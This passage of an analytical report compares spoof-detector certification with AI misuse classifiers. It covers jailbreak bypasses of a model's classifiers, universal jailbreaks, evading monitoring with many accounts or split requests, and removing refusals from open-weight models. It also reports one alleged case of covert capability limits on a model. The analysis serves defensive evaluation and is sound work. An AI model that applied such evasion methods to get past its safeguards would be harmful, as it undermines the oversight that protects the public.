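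Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. The company had also set its threshold to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it thought the attackers had got only into this "safety margin". The bypass could be minor even if the headline that somebody had jailbroken the model was true, because a single bypass is not a universal one. But Anthropic was judging the seriousness of a failure in its own product, with a great deal of revenue at stake.

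Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure again applies to one known attack. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

By August, Anthropic was loosening its controls on biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the policy to exempt harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally stopped harmful requests but did not report how many it missed.

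In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would hold back general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to make sure safety measures keep up with the pace of development.

The decision illustrates a problem that spoof detectors rarely face. A classifier can lose value even if its miss rate stays the same, because each miss becomes more dangerous when the model behind it contains more knowledge. A test result from the previous model would still be accurate, but the level of risk that made it acceptable would have changed.

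### What carries over from spoof detection

In both fields, attackers can choose any method and need only one that works, so a low average success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defense is secure. The first Constitutional Classifiers stopped more than 95% of the machine-written attacks in one test, but a person found a universal jailbreak in another.

The rule of looking at the worst species also applies to misuse classifiers, with subjects and languages in place of masks. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards could be uneven even within one category of misuse, so that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A single figure for "biology" can hide such a gap, just as a single APCER for six kinds of fake can hide a high error rate on one of them.

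Systems that use these classifiers can also fail in a way that resembles an injection attack, in which a criminal gets around a working liveness check by feeding video into a bank's app. In the first bounty, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had recognised the harmful answers. A fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens before the answer stopped.

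A test result applies only to the version and threshold tested, as it does for liveness software. The prototype's record would not apply to a system that refused a hundredth as much traffic.

### How many successes an attacker needs

A criminal who fools a liveness check once has opened the account. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need correct answers to dozens of questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of N steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, then:

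chance of getting detailed answers to every step = 0.6ᴺ

That is 0.6% for ten steps and less than one in 27,000 for 20. OpenAI makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, which take a model dozens or hundreds of turns. A classifier that misses a fair number of requests might therefore still prevent most harm, whereas a spoof detector with the same miss rate would be useless.

The argument fails once somebody has a universal jailbreak, because the steps are no longer independent. The technique that worked on the first question will probably work on the rest, so the chance of succeeding on all N questions is close to 1 rather than 0.6ᴺ. It therefore makes sense to test for universal jailbreaks in particular, and an occasional single success in a bounty matters less than it would in iBeta's laboratory. How much a single success matters also depends on the crime, since one working exploit for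 a widely used program could do a lot of damage.

### What the operator can see and change

A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers made about 53,000 queries for each serious vulnerability they found in the earlier design. Those queries came from many people, but anyone who repeatedly sets off a classifier gives the operator a reason to investigate or close the account. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests.

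The maker of a fingerprint reader on an office door rarely has any of this. The maker may never learn that someone got in with a fake finger made of glue, and the owner may not install an update for years. A remote identity check that runs on a server falls between the two, since its operator can also keep recordings and change the software centrally. The difference therefore depends more on whether the maker operates the detector or ships it to customers than on whether the detector is used for biometrics or AI.

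Classifiers that are run centrally can also be repaired much faster. Anthropic deployed a new classifier for every Fable 5 user less than three weeks after the government acted on Amazon's report, and it could have deployed a cruder fix sooner. For such systems, the speed of repair may matter as much as the test result.

Outside testers can also benefit from central operation. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute its internal policy on biology, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack the others separately. A tester with that much access can find weaknesses that an iBeta tester, who holds masks in front of a finished product, would probably miss.

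An operator who monitors users can't ban everyone who triggers an alarm, because most of them are innocent. Attackers can also evade monitoring the same way they get around a limit on attempts, by using many accounts or practising on another model.

Attackers also have an advantage because jailbreaks are usually text, which is easy to share. A forger who learns a new recipe for silicone masks still has to buy the silicone and make a mask for each victim, but anyone who finds a jailbreak can post it online for many others to use the same day. The UK AI Security Institute needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak the weaker system it tested, because someone else had already published the attack.

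### Deciding what counts as harmful

Errors are harder to count for misuse classifiers than for biometric detectors, because the right classification depends on a policy that reasonable people dispute. Biometric testers know the right answer for every presentation, since a photograph held up to a camera is a fake whatever the person holding it intends.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. The requests in between are difficult to classify. For example, companies pay professionals to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and the professionals' requests can look exactly like a criminal's. Biology has the same problem, because research on toxins can also lead to medicines. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of a snake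 venom that make blood pressure collapse.

If vaccine researchers and would-be attackers send the same messages, the total variation distance between their requests is zero. By the theoretical limit on detection, no classifier can then block a larger share of the attackers than of the researchers.

When the content of a request doesn't show whether it is harmful, the developer has to verify who is asking. Anthropic lets approved cybersecurity organisations use a version of its model without the restrictions on cyberattacks, and has planned a similar arrangement for biologists. These programmes resemble signed capture in biometrics, which also verifies the source instead of relying on the content. They share its weakness, because an attacker who steals an approved user's account has valid credentials.

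Companies can also choose what to prohibit for reasons that have little to do with public safety. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". A tester measuring how reliably Fable 5 blocked prohibited requests would have got different results before and after that change, even though no one had become better or worse at detecting them.

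An error rate for a misuse classifier therefore means little without the policy that defined the errors. The 85% reduction after Anthropic rewrote its biology policy in August includes both requests that the classifier had flagged by mistake under the old rules and requests that it had flagged correctly.

The seriousness of a failure can also change over time. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks that considers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. In the company's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else knew of the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

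Better tools thus have opposite effects in the two fields' scoring systems. Under the draft standard for injection attacks, they make an attack easier, so an old product can fail a test it once passed. On Anthropic's scale, they can make a jailbreak less important, because criminals could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's approach is a sound way to decide which failure to fix first, but it could also let a company rate its safeguards more favourably as dangerous abilities spread, even though the world had become no safer.

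### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, where nobody else can see their requests or cut off their access. They can switch off the classifier and use cheap, well-known methods to remove the model's tendency to refuse. If the developer later finds a weakness, it can't recall the copies. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

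Tests of such a model's classifier would help a buyer judge the risk of accidental misuse by people who leave it on, but not the risk from a determined attacker. Even a fixed fingerprint reader offers more protection, because a burglar can't take it home and remove the sensor. Developers might do better by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that this can work, but says it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge without losing useful knowledge.

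Open models also limit how long a closed model's classifier remains useful. In late 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. While a closed model can give dangerous help that no open model can, its classifier restricts access to help that is hard to get elsewhere. Once an open model can give the same help, a criminal can use that model instead, even if the classifier still blocks every attack in its test.

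The months in between still give defenders time to use the new capability themselves and governments time to prepare for its spread. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". If a model can find software flaws, a classifier that blocks misuse for six months gives programmers that long to find and repair the flaws first.

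## How red-team refresh works and what it costs

A detector stays useful for longer if someone keeps attacking it with new methods and fixing the failures they find. A red-team refresh repeats an evaluation with newly made attacks, either on a schedule or after an event such as the release of a much better face generator. The name comes from red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf.

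### From a new attack to a repaired detector

In a full refresh, testers collect new attacks, reproduce and grade them, and run them against the detector. Engineers then repair the detector, testers run both old and new attacks against the repaired version, and someone publishes the results.

New attacks for the test set come from incident reports, research papers and red teams, and each source misses some. Incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. When a deepfake passes a bank's liveness check, the bank's records show an ordinary new customer, and the bank may not discover the fraud for months, if ever. Researchers tend to publish new attacks, which may not be the ones criminals use, and a red team finds only the attacks its members think of.

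Testers then have to rebuild each attack, often from a short description. A badly made copy will fail, and the laboratory may wrongly conclude that the detector is safe. Grading an attack by the money, time and skill it takes keeps the laboratory from spending weeks on something few criminals could carry out. But a grade becomes outdated when somebody automates the attack.

During the repair, a detector may learn incidental features of the examples instead of the attack itself, as WARD did when it began to flag harmless pop-ups. A detector trained only on the latest fakes may also stop recognising old ones, because retraining changes the internal numbers that store what a neural network learned earlier. Mixing old examples into the training data reduces this risk, but only retesting the detector on old fakes can show whether it worked.

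Suppose a detector stops 98% of attacks from each of 20 species and 10% from a new one. Engineers retrain it, and it now stops 99% of attacks from the new species but only 40% from one of the old ones. Its average over all 21 species has risen from 93.8% to 95.3%. An attacker could succeed 90% of the time with the new species before retraining, and can now succeed 60% of the time with that old one.

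The retest is also easy to leave unfinished, as happened with the UK AI Security Institute's check of the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

### Shared toolboxes

Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying the security of IT products. Laboratories that evaluate biometric systems under it use shared lists of attacks called toolboxes. BIO-iTC, a group of certification bodies, laboratories, vendors and academics, maintains separate toolboxes for faces, fingerprints, eyes and veins. Its *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022) gives the rules for using them to test systems that unlock devices such as phones. Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security* lists a new version of the rules from March 2025.

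The toolboxes are meant to stop two laboratories from reaching different verdicts on a product because they tried different fakes. Each entry explains how to make and present a fake, and evaluators may not skip any entry. In its October 2024 guidance, BIO-iTC tells evaluators to make three fakes for each of three people and present each fake ten times. The product passes if it accepts each fake no more than once in ten attempts. If it accepts a fake twice, the evaluator presents that fake ten more times, and a third acceptance fails the product.

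A product can pass this stage despite a real weakness. If one of the nine fakes works 20% of the time and the others never work, the product will pass about 41% of the time. The evaluator then has a second chance to find the weakness in a penetration test, which involves trying to improve the most successful fakes, perhaps with a clearer image or a different subject. BIO-iTC expects both stages to fit into one week.

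BIO-iTC can update a toolbox at any time. The face toolbox was at version 2 in November 2021 and later reached version 4. Evaluators must search for attacks published since the toolbox's date and report them, but they can't use a substantially new attack until BIO-iTC includes it in a new version. A laboratory could therefore know of a promising attack and pass a product without trying it. Evaluations also normally use the version current when they started, so vendors have a fixed target. These rules make results comparable but slow the response to new attacks.

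Old attacks also need upkeep. Fake fingerprints made of glue dry out and harden, and may become less effective within weeks. BIO-iTC therefore requires laboratories that reuse stored fakes to test some fresh ones alongside them. Otherwise, a laboratory could conclude that a detector had improved when the fakes had only deteriorated.

FIDO's list of attacks is part of its certification requirements, so it changes when the requirements do. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake video in 2023, then published new versions of the requirements in April 2024 and January 2025. Its notes on those versions describe a second certification programme and mostly editorial corrections.

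### Hidden tests

For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), developers sent software to NIST, which ran it on secret test images that never left its own computers. NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of attack. All nine were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST did not reveal which ones it had chosen. It wanted to encourage detectors that work against many attacks and discourage tuning to a few.

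After seeing the results, NIST named three types that several developers could detect well and kept the other six secret. The table gives the lowest share of impersonation attacks that any algorithm missed when it rejected 1% of genuine images:

| Attack | Missed by the best algorithm |
|---|---|
| Printed or replayed photo | 0% |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% |
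| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results. NIST also tested detectors on people who only wanted to hide their own identity, and in that test the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks.

The second row shows a benefit of controlling the test images. The ordinary print and replay images usually show the edge of the photo or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in to exclude these, every algorithm made more errors, and some made many more. Those detectors had probably learned to detect a tablet as well as a fake face, which would not help against an attacker who holds the tablet closer to the camera.

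NIST accepted entries for this hidden test only in January and February 2023, so it was not a red-team refresh. Slides from 2025 show that NIST planned to restart the test later that year with new datasets.

NIST has continued its test of morph detection. A morph blends photographs of two people into one image that may match both, which could let them share a passport. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST adds new kinds of morph as techniques emerge, most recently two made with diffusion models. Detectors that use only the suspect image still perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds. Among detectors that compare it with a second photo, one of the leading ones catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine images.

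A continuing test helps only if developers keep entering it, and NIST's *FATE MORPH* lists just four algorithms added between January 2025 and January 2026. However, NIST has the software developers submitted in earlier years. It could run an old entry on each new set of morphs to measure how an unchanged detector's performance declines, which none of the deepfake studies did cleanly.

### Competitions and bounties

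Competitions such as LivDet publicly refresh a list of attacks at regular intervals. A newer competition covers forged identity cards and passports. Biometric Update's *Entries open for IJCB 2026 competition on ID card and passport forgery* explains that privacy limits the supply of document images, so many developers overtrain on the same ones. The organisers will provide an evaluation protocol that researchers can use afterwards. But competitors usually submit research software, so a good result is weak evidence that a vendor has updated the product a bank installed years ago.

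With a standing bug bounty, outsiders can report a working attack at any time and get paid for it, so the company may hear of a new technique within days. When no reports arrive, though, the company can't tell whether the detector is strong or the attackers have lost interest. To find out, it would need to record how many people tried and for how long, as Anthropic did when it counted the queries made against its classifiers. The reward also has to compete with what a criminal could earn by using or selling the attack.

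### Repairs from a few examples

A company that learns of a new jailbreak may have only a handful of examples, too few to train a classifier in the ordinary way. *Rapid Response* (2024) addresses this with "proliferation", in which a language model writes many variations on the examples and engineers train the classifier on the enlarged set. In the paper's benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks both in and outside the training set, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly.

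The method shortens the repair, but the repair can't start until someone recognises that a conversation was an attack, and the method doesn't make that happen sooner. The paper lists real-time jailbreak detection among the subjects that need more research. The variations may also differ from the ones an attacker would develop. A model can easily rewrite a jailbreak in 50 styles without finding a change that would get it past the repaired classifier.

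### A detector that learns from paid attackers

BitMind, a deepfake-detection company, has tried to make the cycle continuous. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a competition on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants submit synthetic images and videos, and others submit detectors. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. Participants who submit fakes earn more when those fakes fool the current detectors, so they have a reason to use the newest generators.

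Each round, the best detector takes the whole prize for images or for video. The score rewards both correct decisions (M) and accurate probabilities (B):

score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

A detector with M = 0.9 and B = 0.5 scores 0.63, which is worse than one with 0.7 for both. This discourages entrants from submitting a detector that is usually right but very overconfident when it is wrong. BitMind builds its commercial product from the winning designs and trains it further.

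Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of that product on one fixed set of images and one fixed set of videos:

| Version | AUROC on images | AUROC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version had never trained on output from the generators in the test, but the later versions had trained on other output from them. The table therefore measures how well BitMind repaired known gaps, not how well its detectors handle generators they have never seen. The winning designs also changed along with the training data, and the researchers have not yet run the experiment that would separate the effects of design and data.

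The April version, left unchanged, caught 92.3% of images and 80.0% of videos that participants made in late June and early July. That is encouraging for a detector more than two months old, but the test included no genuine material, so it could not measure false alarms under the same conditions. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of genuine items, the detector caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos collected from social media in 2024.

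The same image detector may show the danger of following the latest attacks. It had an AUROC of 0.991 on a panel of 21 image generators but 0.674 on faces from DFDC, an older face-swap collection. Miyachi and Uys attribute the lower score partly to the modern material that dominates the detector's training. They do not report how earlier versions did on those faces, so the detector may never have been good at them. BitMind's separate model for videos of people reached 0.947 on DFDC, which suggests that a supplier can cover old attacks with a specialized model.

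Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, whose product they evaluated. They released the testing software and offered the tested version through the company's commercial service, so outsiders could repeat the tests. They did not release the model, so outsiders can no longer check the published figures once the service moves to a newer version. The four-hour cycle applies to the competition, while the product versions in the table are roughly two to three months apart.

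### How often is often enough?

The right interval depends on how quickly effective attacks appear. Suppose they appear at random, once every six months on average. After t months, the chance that none has appeared is:

P(none) = e^(−t/6)

That is 61% after three months, 14% after a year, 2% after the two years between LivDet competitions and 0.25% after three years.

An attack also remains usable while defenders discover it, repair the detector and retest it. Let L be the total delay in months and T the interval between refreshes. Just after a repair reaches users, the detector is still exposed to attacks from the last L months. Just before the next repair, it is exposed to attacks from the last L + T months. Averaging over the cycle gives:

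share of time exposed = 1 − e^(−L/6) × (1 − e^(−T/6)) / (T/6)

| Refresh interval | No delay | Two-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 8% | 34% | 66% |
| Three months | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| One year | 57% | 69% | 84% |
| Three years | 83% | 88% | 94% |

If a company takes six months to act on red-team results, switching from quarterly to monthly refreshes reduces its exposure only from 71% to 66%. If it kept the quarterly schedule and cut the delay to two months, its exposure would fall to 44%.

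The table's figures are optimistic for the defenders because they are based on the assumption that every refresh finds all the attacks that have had time to surface and that every repair works. They do not measure how much fraud would occur, since "exposed" means only that a working attack exists.

The rate of one attack every six months is an assumption, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate the actual rate. A laboratory with a frozen copy of a certified detector could collect that data by recording when each new attack first became available, whether it beat the copy, and how many hours testers spent looking. The hours matter because testers who search longer will probably find more attacks.

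Even good records would leave the rate of new attacks uncertain. If a laboratory found six effective attacks in three years, its best estimate would be two a year, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 4.4. The chance of a year without a new attack could be from 48% at the lowest rate to 1% at the highest. A single year without one would still be compatible with a rate of three a year.

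Attacks may also arrive in clusters, for instance when a powerful new generator becomes free to download. For the same average rate, clustering makes years with few or no attacks more common, but it also brings several attacks at once. A laboratory should therefore be ready to refresh its tests after such a release without waiting for the next scheduled refresh.

### Public lists and secret ones

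The Common Criteria toolboxes are public, so outsiders can judge whether the attacks are relevant and other laboratories can repeat them. Vendors can also train their detectors on exactly those attacks, much as FIDO's advance disclosure allows.

NIST's secrecy makes tuning harder, but it leaves buyers with a result they can't interpret. If a border agency reads that the best algorithm missed 13% of "type 4" attacks, it can't tell whether type 4 is a simple trick or an elaborate disguise, or whether the testers made the fakes well. It has to trust NIST, which is easier than trusting a vendor's private test because NIST does not sell detectors.

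Each use of a hidden test also leaks a little information about it. Suppose a developer submits nine variants of a detector to a hidden test containing 600 fakes, and each variant's true miss rate is 10%. By luck alone, the best of the nine may appear to miss only about 8%. NIST lets developers enter its continuing morph test only once every four months, so nine attempts would take more than two and a half years.

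The sensible compromise is for testers to keep attacks secret while using them and publish them afterward. NIST did something similar when it named the attacks that many developers could already stop. BitMind's competition releases its fakes in weekly batches, which lets outsiders check that a batch is newer than the detector. An independent auditor could inspect the still-secret attacks and confirm that the testers made them competently.

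Neither arrangement guarantees that a detector will catch attacks outside the list. Ngan and colleagues describe the possible attacks on a biometric system as "an open-ended set", and a refresh tests a few more of them. A new list of masks still omits injection attacks, which NIST's test excluded, and attackers can adapt to the repaired detector as soon as it is available.

### Reporting the speed of repair

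Because some attack will eventually succeed, a buyer needs to know how hard it is to find and what happens next. Suppliers should report three more measures beside their error rates:

- **Effort to bypass** is the time, money or number of attempts that skilled testers need to find an attack that works repeatedly. If they find none, the supplier should report how much effort they spent.
- **Time to detect** runs from the first successful attack to the moment the operator learns of it.
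- **Time to repair** runs from that moment until a retested fix reaches users.

These measures can reverse a comparison based on error rates. Suppose product A misses 1% of the attacks on a laboratory's list and product B misses 3%. A's supplier takes a year to detect a new attack and repair the product, while B's takes two weeks. If an effective attack appears every six months on average, and each supplier works on attacks as they arrive, A will be vulnerable to at least one of these attacks 86% of the time and B about 7%. A buyer who expects determined attackers should probably prefer B, provided that B's misses are not concentrated in one easy attack species.

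Suppliers could manipulate the new figures as well. A company that never notices its worst failures will appear to detect attacks quickly, because those failures never enter the average. A red team can reduce this problem by attacking the live system without warning the staff who monitor it, since the team knows exactly when it first succeeded. Repair time should be measured until most users have the fix, which will usually take longer for door readers than for classifiers on a company's own servers.

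### The objections

The routine part of refreshing tests may cost less than vendors fear. iBeta's time limits add up to 48 hours of attacks for a complete Level 1 test and 120 for Level 2. If the 108 companies that had passed Level 1 by January 2026, and the 66 that had passed Level 2, retested one product every quarter at each level they had passed, the attacks would take about 52,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 30 full-time testers. That is not an impossible burden for an industry that protects bank accounts, though it excludes reports, repairs and the invention of new attacks.

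Testing would take longer each quarter if laboratories never dropped an old attack. A Level 1 list that starts with six species and gains two each quarter has 30 after three years, and testing them all takes 240 hours. A laboratory could instead test every new species and a rotating third of the old ones. It would then check each old species every nine months, so it could take that long to notice that a detector no longer catches an old attack.

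The more serious objection is a shortage of skilled testers. Many people can follow instructions for making a paper mask, but few can work out which mask a particular detector will accept. More frequent tests could leave those few people with less time for each test, making each one worse. Shared toolboxes help because other laboratories can reuse an attack that one laboratory discovers. For misuse classifiers, automated attackers can do much of the search for new attacks, so frequent refreshes are more practical than for detectors tested with silicone masks.

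Changing the test also makes results harder to compare from year to year. A detector can improve and still score worse if the new attacks are harder. NIST also renamed one of the error rates in its morph reports in June 2025 to match a new ISO standard, but a new name is easy to track.

Laboratories can check whether a new list of attacks is harder by running an old detector on it. Suppose a product stopped 95% of the attacks on last year's list, and its updated version stops 90% of those on this year's. If last year's version stops only 80% of the new attacks, the new list is harder, and the update has recovered 10 of the 15 points the old version lost.

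## What a certificate should say and when it should lapse

Renewed testing protects buyers only if a bad result can narrow or end the certificate they rely on. iBeta's letter about FacePAD 2.4.2 has no expiry date. It records a test of one version in July 2025, so it will stay accurate indefinitely, but a bank that receives a copy in 2029 will have to judge for itself how far to rely on it.

In other schemes, a certificate may expire on a set date. The certifier can also suspend it while the vendor deals with a problem, or revoke it permanently, which some schemes call withdrawal. The schemes differ most in whether a new attack on an unchanged product counts as a problem.

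### What a buyer can read off a certificate

The FIDO Alliance certified Dynamic Liveness, iProov's face verification product, in July 2024 (FIDO Alliance, 2024). The certificate lists the laboratory, the test date, the versions of the requirements and policy, an expiry date and three error rates, including an IAPAR of 0.00%. It omits the attack species and the product's software version, although buyers can find the version, 9.0.3, in the FIDO Alliance's online list of certified products.

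In that list, Candour, a Finnish company, has an IAPAR of 1.76%, Aware has 1.05% and Veriff has 0.90%. These are probably averages over all the attack species. FIDO's protocol calls for 150 attacks with each of 14 species, so a rate for a single species would be a multiple of 0.67%, and none of these figures is. They match 37, 22 and 19 successes in 2,100 attacks. Candour's 37 successes could have come from just four species, with no more than ten from any one, and the product would still meet FIDO's stricter limit. An attacker who chose one of the worst species would then succeed 6.7% of the time, almost four times the published rate.

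The EU's scheme for certifying IT products under Common Criteria, known as EUCC, describes the attacker instead. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), each certificate states a level from 1 to 5 for how thoroughly the laboratory looked for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Levels 1 and 2 count as "substantial" assurance and levels 3 to 5 as "high". An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), added that the published report should describe threats the tested functions do not counter, if potential users might need to know about them. For a liveness check, that description would be the place to mention injection.

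### FIDO's three years

FIDO Alliance (2023) requires vendors of face verification products to get a new certificate after three years and allows them six more months to finish. iProov's certificate runs for three and a half years, from 24 July 2024 to 24 January 2028, so the printed date may include the six-month grace period. But Candour's certificate expires on the same day, and its number contains the date 13 December 2024. If that is the start date, its term is three years and six weeks. The policy doesn't explain either certificate's expiry date. If iProov could claim the grace period on top of the printed date, it would have four years between tests.

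The face verification entries on FIDO's list cite version 1.5 of this policy, from December 2023, although iProov's own certificate cites version 1.4. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* now lists a separate face verification policy, version 1.0, as active, so vendors applying today should check which policy will apply. Version 1.5 also covers biometric components, such as a fingerprint sensor that another company builds into its own product, but sets no fixed term for their certification.

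When a certified product changes, its vendor may need a delta certification, which reviews the changes and updates the existing certificate without extending it. If a component's matching software has changed substantially, the laboratory can run the new software on data from the earlier test, provided the vendor never received that data. This lets the laboratory check with little work whether the update has made the product worse, but not how the update handles attacks that nobody had recorded.

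No rule in version 1.5 requires a retest solely because a new attack appears. The closest rule requires submitting an impact analysis when someone identifies a software vulnerability. A vendor could argue that a better deepfake isn't a vulnerability in its software, since the detector is working as designed. FIDO's staff can suspend a certificate after a "suspension event", but the policy doesn't define that term, so staff could decide whether a new attack counts.

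FIDO can change its requirements immediately if a widespread threat emerges. It then stops issuing certificates under the old version, but its policy does not cancel existing ones. FIDO explains that ending a version does not mean the products certified under it have become untrustworthy.

These rules can discourage vendors from improving their detectors. A delta certification has to follow a version of the requirements that is still active. Suppose FIDO adds a difficult new attack to its list. A vendor that retrains its detector and needs a delta certification must meet the new requirements, while a competitor that leaves its old detector unchanged can keep its certificate until it expires.

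Removing a certificate is also slow. FIDO gives a vendor at least 30 days' notice of a suspension and revokes the certificate only when it expires or has been suspended for more than 180 days. A product with a known weakness could keep some form of certified status for seven months after the first notice. FIDO removes a suspended product from its public list but does not announce the suspension, so a bank that checked the list when it bought the product would have to keep checking it to find out.

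### Rules that respond to new attacks

EUCC certificates can last five years, or longer with a national authority's approval. That is a long time for a detector, but EUCC also requires the certificate's holder to watch for reports of vulnerabilities, analyse any that might affect the product, and calculate how much effort an attacker would need to exploit them. If an attacker within the certified level could exploit a weakness and the holder can't fix it, the certifier must withdraw the certificate.

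The scheme also provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when the threats to it change. The same laboratory reuses whatever results still apply and concentrates on searching for vulnerabilities. Under the 2025 amendment, if the product passes, the certifier confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. For example, a liveness check that no longer stopped injected video might receive a new certificate limited to use on cameras that the owner controls.

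EUCC makes a suspension more visible than FIDO does. The holder must tell its customers and the public, and the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes the status of every certificate. A suspension normally lasts up to 42 days, though the national authority can extend it to a year.

The company with the most to lose from a bad result still does the first analysis of a new attack. National authorities provide an outside check by sampling at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose 4% at random, a product would have an 82% chance (0.96⁵) of completing a five-year term without being sampled. But they choose according to risk, so a product in a field where attacks change quickly should be more likely to be sampled.

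France has stricter rules for remote identity checks. Its scheme is known as PVID, from the French term for a provider of such checks, and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI runs it. ANSSI's *Prestataires de vérification d’identité à distance* (2021) limits certificates to two years and connects new attacks to new tests in several steps:

1. The provider revises its assessment of the risk of identity fraud at least once a year, and whenever the threat or the state of the art changes.
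2. Each revision obliges the provider to rerun its tests, which it must also do every year.
3. If the error rates are worse than those the provider has declared, it must report this to ANSSI immediately, as an incident.
4. ANSSI can then keep, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

The required list of risks already included digital masks and injected video in 2021, years before anyone published a European test for injection. But the provider runs the repeat tests itself and keeps the results confidential. ANSSI's *Portées de certification des services* (2021) requires no outside surveillance audit during the two-year term, though the agency can order a check at any time with notice. Renewal requires another full audit, according to *What is a Remote Identity Verification Provider (PVID)?*, a guide from LSTI, one of the scheme's auditors. ANSSI estimates that a complete evaluation takes 45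 to 75 person-days, including 25 to 35 for the biometric tests.

The actual term can be much shorter than the maximum. ANSSI's *Décision de certification d’un service* (2025), which certified a service from the French company Docaposte, is dated 12 August 2025 and was valid only until 27 October that year. A customer who heard in November that the service had been "certified in August" might have assumed nearly two years remained. The decision also shows that ANSSI was still using PVID eight months after Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive injection attack detection certification* reported that a European standard was replacing it.

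If attacks appear at random times, one that appears during a certificate's term will wait half the term, on average, for the next scheduled test:

| Scheme | Maximum term | Average wait for the next scheduled test | Response to a new attack on an unchanged product |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta letter | None stated | No test scheduled | None |
| FIDO face verification | 3 years, plus 6 months' grace | 18 months | Impact analysis, if the attack counts as a software vulnerability |
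| EUCC | 5 years, or longer with approval | 30 months | Impact analysis, then possible re-assessment or withdrawal |
| PVID | 2 years | 12 months, or 6 for the provider's own test | New risk assessment and new tests |

An expiry date could replace a rule about new attacks only if certificates lasted a very short time. To cut the average wait between a new attack and the next retest to one month, a scheme would have to retest every product every two months.

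### When a new attack should end a certificate

EUCC's rules suit products in which a vulnerability either exists or doesn't. Every spoof detector lets some fakes through, so finding one more fake that works proves little. A certificate for a detector needs to limit how many attacks may succeed, as FIDO does with ten in 150, and to describe the attacker. It should lapse if a laboratory can exceed that limit using a method that such an attacker could afford.

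A sound product can also exceed the limit by chance. Suppose a detector lets through 5% of attacks from every species, which is within FIDO's stricter limit of 7%. In 150 independent attacks, it has a 13% chance of letting through 11 or more. If a laboratory tries ten new species during the certificate's term, the chance that at least one will appear to break the limit is 76%. Requiring the laboratory to confirm each failure with 150 fresh attacks reduces that to about 16%. The certifier could suspend the certificate after the first failure, to warn buyers while the laboratory repeats the test, and revoke it if the product fails again.

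Applied to iBeta's July 2025 test, these ideas would produce a certificate like this:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Product | FacePAD 2.4.2 on the iBar 600E, at the threshold tested |
| Result | No successes in 150 attacks with each of six named species. The true rate for each could still be 2%, or more if repeated attacks gave similar results |
| Attacker | Eight hours and $30 of materials per species, with good photos and videos of a willing victim |
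| Not tested | Injection, face matching, and attacks developed against this product |
| Dates | Tested in July 2025, expires in July 2026 |
| Retest | After any change to the detector or threshold, or when someone reports a new attack within the same budget |
| Status | Current, suspended or revoked, on a public page that gives the reason |

The one-year term is a matter of judgement. It is meant to catch attacks that nobody reports, so a scheme with active testers and good incident reports could set a longer one.

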